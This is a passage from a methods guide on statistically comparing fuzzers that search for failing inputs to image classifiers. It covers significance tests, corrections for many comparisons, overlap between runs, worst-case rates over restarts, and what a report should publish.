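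The Mann-Whitney test assumes that two equally good fuzzers also have equally variable results, which is doubtful for pairs such as DeepHunter and TensorFuzz. The Brunner-Munzel test checks whether A12 differs from 0.5 without this assumption, although its usual form needs about ten results per group. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) switched to this test when its two groups had different variances.

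The software's settings can also affect the *p* value. *RandSet* (2026), which describes a way to shrink the pool a fuzzer picks from, used ten runs per fuzzer and repeatedly reports a *p* value of 0.000183. A bell-curve approximation gives this value when all ten runs of one fuzzer beat all ten of the other, but the exact value is 0.000011. The difference doesn't matter at a threshold of 0.05, but it can after a correction for many comparisons.

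### Comparing 21 configurations

Seven coverage criteria and three picking rules, as in the experiments of Vekariya and colleagues, make 21 configurations and 21 × 20/2 = 210 pairs. If all 21 are equally good, tests at the 5% level will wrongly declare a difference in about 10 pairs. (With five runs each, an exact Mann-Whitney test gives about 7, because the highest *p* value it can return below 0.05 is 0.032.)

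These false alarms come in clusters because one configuration with lucky runs can appear to beat many of the other 20. These apparent wins look like a convincing pattern, but they all come from the same lucky runs.

The best remedy is to make fewer comparisons. A researcher who has designed one new configuration can compare it with the other 20 and ignore the remaining 190 pairs, which lowers the expected number of false alarms to one. A researcher can also answer the main questions with 24 tests, 3 to compare the three picking rules and 21 to compare the seven criteria.

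If all 210 pairs matter, a strict correction requires the smallest *p* value to be below 0.05/210, or 0.00024. The Mann-Whitney test can produce a value that low only with at least eight runs per configuration.

*SoK* recommends first using an analysis of variance (ANOVA) to test whether the configurations differ at all. If they do, a follow-up test identifies which pairs differ, using the Tukey-Kramer method for all pairs or the Dunnett method for comparisons with one reference fuzzer. The bootstrap version resamples the results many times as if all configurations were equal and records the largest of the 210 test statistics each time. A pair counts as different only if its statistic in the original results exceeds the level that the largest one reaches in 5% of the resamplings. This accounts for the way a lucky configuration can affect many pairs at once.

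Another option is to sort the configurations into groups. The Scott-Knott test, which *Accuracy Can Lie* uses, orders them by mean and splits the list wherever the two parts differ significantly. Readers get a few groups instead of 210 *p* values, but two configurations on either side of a split may be nearly alike.

Strong results can survive a correction for multiple comparisons. In *RandSet*, 21 of the 28 comparisons on seven programs had *p* values below 0.05. Chance alone would produce one or two. Eighteen of the 21 would remain significant after a Holm-Bonferroni correction for 28 tests.

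### Clusters and rare failures

Fuzzer C finds 250, 262, 270, 688 and 690 failing images in five runs. Its mean is 432, the same as A's, but none of its runs is within 160 of that number. C's mean is 36 higher than B's, yet C finds more failing images in only 10 of the 25 pairings of their runs, an A12 of 0.40. It is therefore correct to report both that C finds 9% more failing images than B on average and that it usually finds fewer.

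When results fall into two clusters, there is usually a cause worth finding. In some runs, the pool may have filled early with copies of one easy image, or the runs may have used two kinds of machine. When Zhang and colleagues ran AFL++ on an empty program, the number of inputs executed followed a bell curve on their own server but had several small peaks in Google's cloud. A plot with one dot per run shows such clusters, which a bar with an error bar would hide.

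Averages also hide rare failures that matter more than the rest. If one run in five finds a stop sign that the classifier mistakes for a speed limit sign, the average is 0.2 such failures per run, which is hard to notice in a total of 432. It is more useful to record whether each run found the failure. Paaßen and colleagues recommend Fisher's exact test for such yes-or-no results, with the odds ratio as the effect size.

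Suppose A finds the stop-sign failure in 6 of 20 runs and B in 1 of 20. A's odds are 6 to 14 and B's are 1 to 19, so the odds ratio is about 8. The *p* value is still 0.09 because there are only seven successes in total. With five runs each, 3 successes against 0 give a *p* value of 0.17, and 4 against 0 give one just below 0.05.

A high count can also come from finding the same few faults over and over. Klees and colleagues collected 57,142 crashing inputs for the program cxxfilt that a standard method had classed as distinct, but nine repairs fixed them all. The fuzzer AFLFast had found many more of these "unique" crashes than AFL but was only slightly more likely to find more bugs. Classifiers have no list of repairs to check against, but an experimenter can at least count distinct combinations of starting image and wrong label.

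### Overlap between runs

The overlap of two runs measures how far they agree on which starting images fail. It is the number of starting images with a failure in both runs divided by the number with a failure in at least one:

$$\text{overlap}(S_1,S_2)=\frac{|S_1\cap S_2|}{|S_1\cup S_2|}$$

*S*₁ and *S*₂ are the sets of starting images that led to at least one failing image in the first and second runs, respectively. The comparison uses starting images because two runs almost never produce the same altered image. A stricter version also requires the wrong label to be the same in both runs.

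If two runs each find failures for 300 of 1,000 starting images and 200 of these are the same, the runs share 200 of the 400 images that failed in either run, an overlap of 0.50. This needs to be compared with the overlap expected by chance, which is about *p*/(2 − *p*) for two unrelated runs with a failure rate of *p*. At a failure rate of 30%, the expected overlap is 0.18, so 0.50 shows that some images are much easier to break than others. At 90%, it is 0.82. Unequal counts also limit the overlap, which can't exceed 0.67 if one run finds failures for 300 images and the other for 200.

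Five runs give ten pairs, and the average overlap of those pairs belongs in the report beside the failure rate. Overlap can also help a tester decide whether to use two fuzzers together. For example, runs of fuzzer A might overlap with each other by 0.70, and runs of fuzzer B might do the same. If a run of A overlaps with a run of B by only 0.30, the fuzzers find different weaknesses and the tester gains from using both. If that overlap is also 0.70, combining the fuzzers adds no more than running one of them again.

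### The worst case over restarts

Researchers who evaluate a classifier's robustness often count an image as broken if any of several random restarts finds a failure. They want to know whether any allowed alteration can fool the classifier, and one success is enough to prove it. Averaging in the unsuccessful restarts would understate the danger, because they don't weaken that proof and an attacker can also try again and keep the best attempt.

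The mean and worst-case failure rates can differ greatly. If every image has a 60% chance of failing in one run, the mean is 60%, but 99% of the images fail at least once in five independent restarts. Suppose that for a second classifier, half the images always fail, 20% fail half the time and 30% never fail. The mean is again 60%, but the worst case over five restarts is only 69%.

A fair comparison gives each fuzzer the same total budget, because extra restarts always help. If two equally good fuzzers each have a 30% chance of breaking any given image in one run, one run breaks 30% of the images and five runs together break 83%. A paper that gave its own method five restarts and the baseline one would therefore report a large improvement. The budget can be measured in altered images, gradient calculations or minutes, as long as it includes every restart.

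Each fuzzer's computing budget should include preparation. AdvGAN, for example, has to train a network before it alters its first image. *SoK* identifies eight papers that divided computing resources unfairly, four of which gave the new fuzzer extra preparation time before timing began. Each fuzzer can still use its budget in the way that suits it best. Splitting it into five short runs offers a way out of an unlucky start, while a single long run can build on what it has found.

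The worst case over five restarts is itself a random result, and five runs provide only one value of it. Someone who has made *n* runs can estimate its average over all possible sets of *R* restarts. For an image that failed in *k* of the *n* runs, the chance that a random set of *R* runs includes a failure is

$$1-\binom{n-k}{R}\bigg/\binom{n}{R}$$

An image that failed in 3 of 20 runs has a 60% probability of failing at least once in five of those runs chosen at random. Averaging this probability over all images gives the expected worst case for five runs.

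More restarts also mean more chances for the label check to be wrong. Suppose each run has a 2% chance of changing a given image so that it no longer shows the same thing, and the classifier's new label counts as a failure. Five restarts would then wrongly record failures for about 10% of the images, and 20 restarts for about 33%. A person should therefore look at a sample of the images that failed in only one restart.

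### What a report must contain

A comparison is easiest to check when it comes with a file that has one line per run, because readers can then calculate any statistic they prefer.

| What to publish | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The result of every run, and which starting images failed | To see clusters and calculate spread, tests and overlap |
| The random seed of every run | To repeat a particular run |
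| The starting images, in order | To give another fuzzer the same start |
| The model's weights | To avoid differences caused by retraining |
| The budget, including restarts, tuning and preparation | To check that both fuzzers had equal resources |
| Versions of the fuzzers, libraries, drivers and hardware | To reproduce random numbers and rounding |
| Discarded runs and configurations, with reasons | To judge whether the authors selected good results |

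A dispute over a comparison of fuzzers can be impossible to settle if the starting files were not kept. *SoK* examined the published code of PolyFuzz, a fuzzer for programs written in several languages. For one program, PolyFuzz's folder held 58 starting files and the rival fuzzer's held 39. Before any fuzzing, PolyFuzz's files covered 814 units of code and the rival's covered 218. PolyFuzz's developers replied that all fuzzers had received the benchmark's files, but the developers had not kept the sets they used.

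For the running example, the text of the report can be as short as this: "In five runs each, A found 432 failing images on average (standard deviation 32) and B found 396 (28). The difference was 36, with a 95% confidence interval from −8 to 80. A12 was 0.80 and the exact two-sided Mann-Whitney test gave *p* = 0.15. We planned five runs and discarded none."

A report should also include the comparisons in which the new tool did worse. *FuzzAgent* lists the four comparisons in which an older tool achieved significantly higher coverage and names the libraries involved.

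### Judging a published comparison

A reader can ask the following questions in order, because a bad answer to an early one often makes the later ones irrelevant.

1. **What does the paper claim?** A claim about one classifier needs less evidence than a claim that a fuzzer is better in general, and the repeats must have varied whatever the claim covers.
2. **Did both fuzzers get the same conditions?** They need the same weights, starting images, total budget and limits on alterations. For the fuzzer FishFuzz, the *SoK* team found that a measuring method that favoured it gave a coverage lead of 8.4%, which shrank to 1.7% with a neutral one.
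3. **Does the baseline isolate the new idea?** The team also replaced the central rule of DARWIN, a fuzzer that learns which alterations to use, with random choices and found no significant difference. That doesn't prove the rule useless, but the published lead over other fuzzers can't be credited to it.
4. **How many runs were there, and what did they vary?** If the paper doesn't give a number, assume one.
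5. **How large is the gap compared with the spread?** Check whether an error bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error, and look for a confidence interval for the difference.
6. **How many comparisons did the authors make?** One significant result among 20 tests is what chance would produce.
7. **Do they treat "not significant" as "equal"?** Only a narrow confidence interval around zero supports equality.
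8. **Does the outcome fit the purpose?** More failing images may be copies of the same few failures.

When each fuzzer ran only once, question 5 has no direct answer, but a reader can divide the percentage gap by 2.8 to get the CV at which two equally good fuzzers would show a gap at least that large one time in 20. If a paper reports 1,150 failing images for its fuzzer and 1,000 for the baseline, the gap is 15% and this CV is about 5%. If the two fuzzers are versions of DeepHunter, whose CV was around 3% in the available measurements, the new version is probably better. If they are versions of TensorFuzz with a CV of 16%, equally good fuzzers would show a gap of 15% or more about half the time, so the comparison has to be run again.
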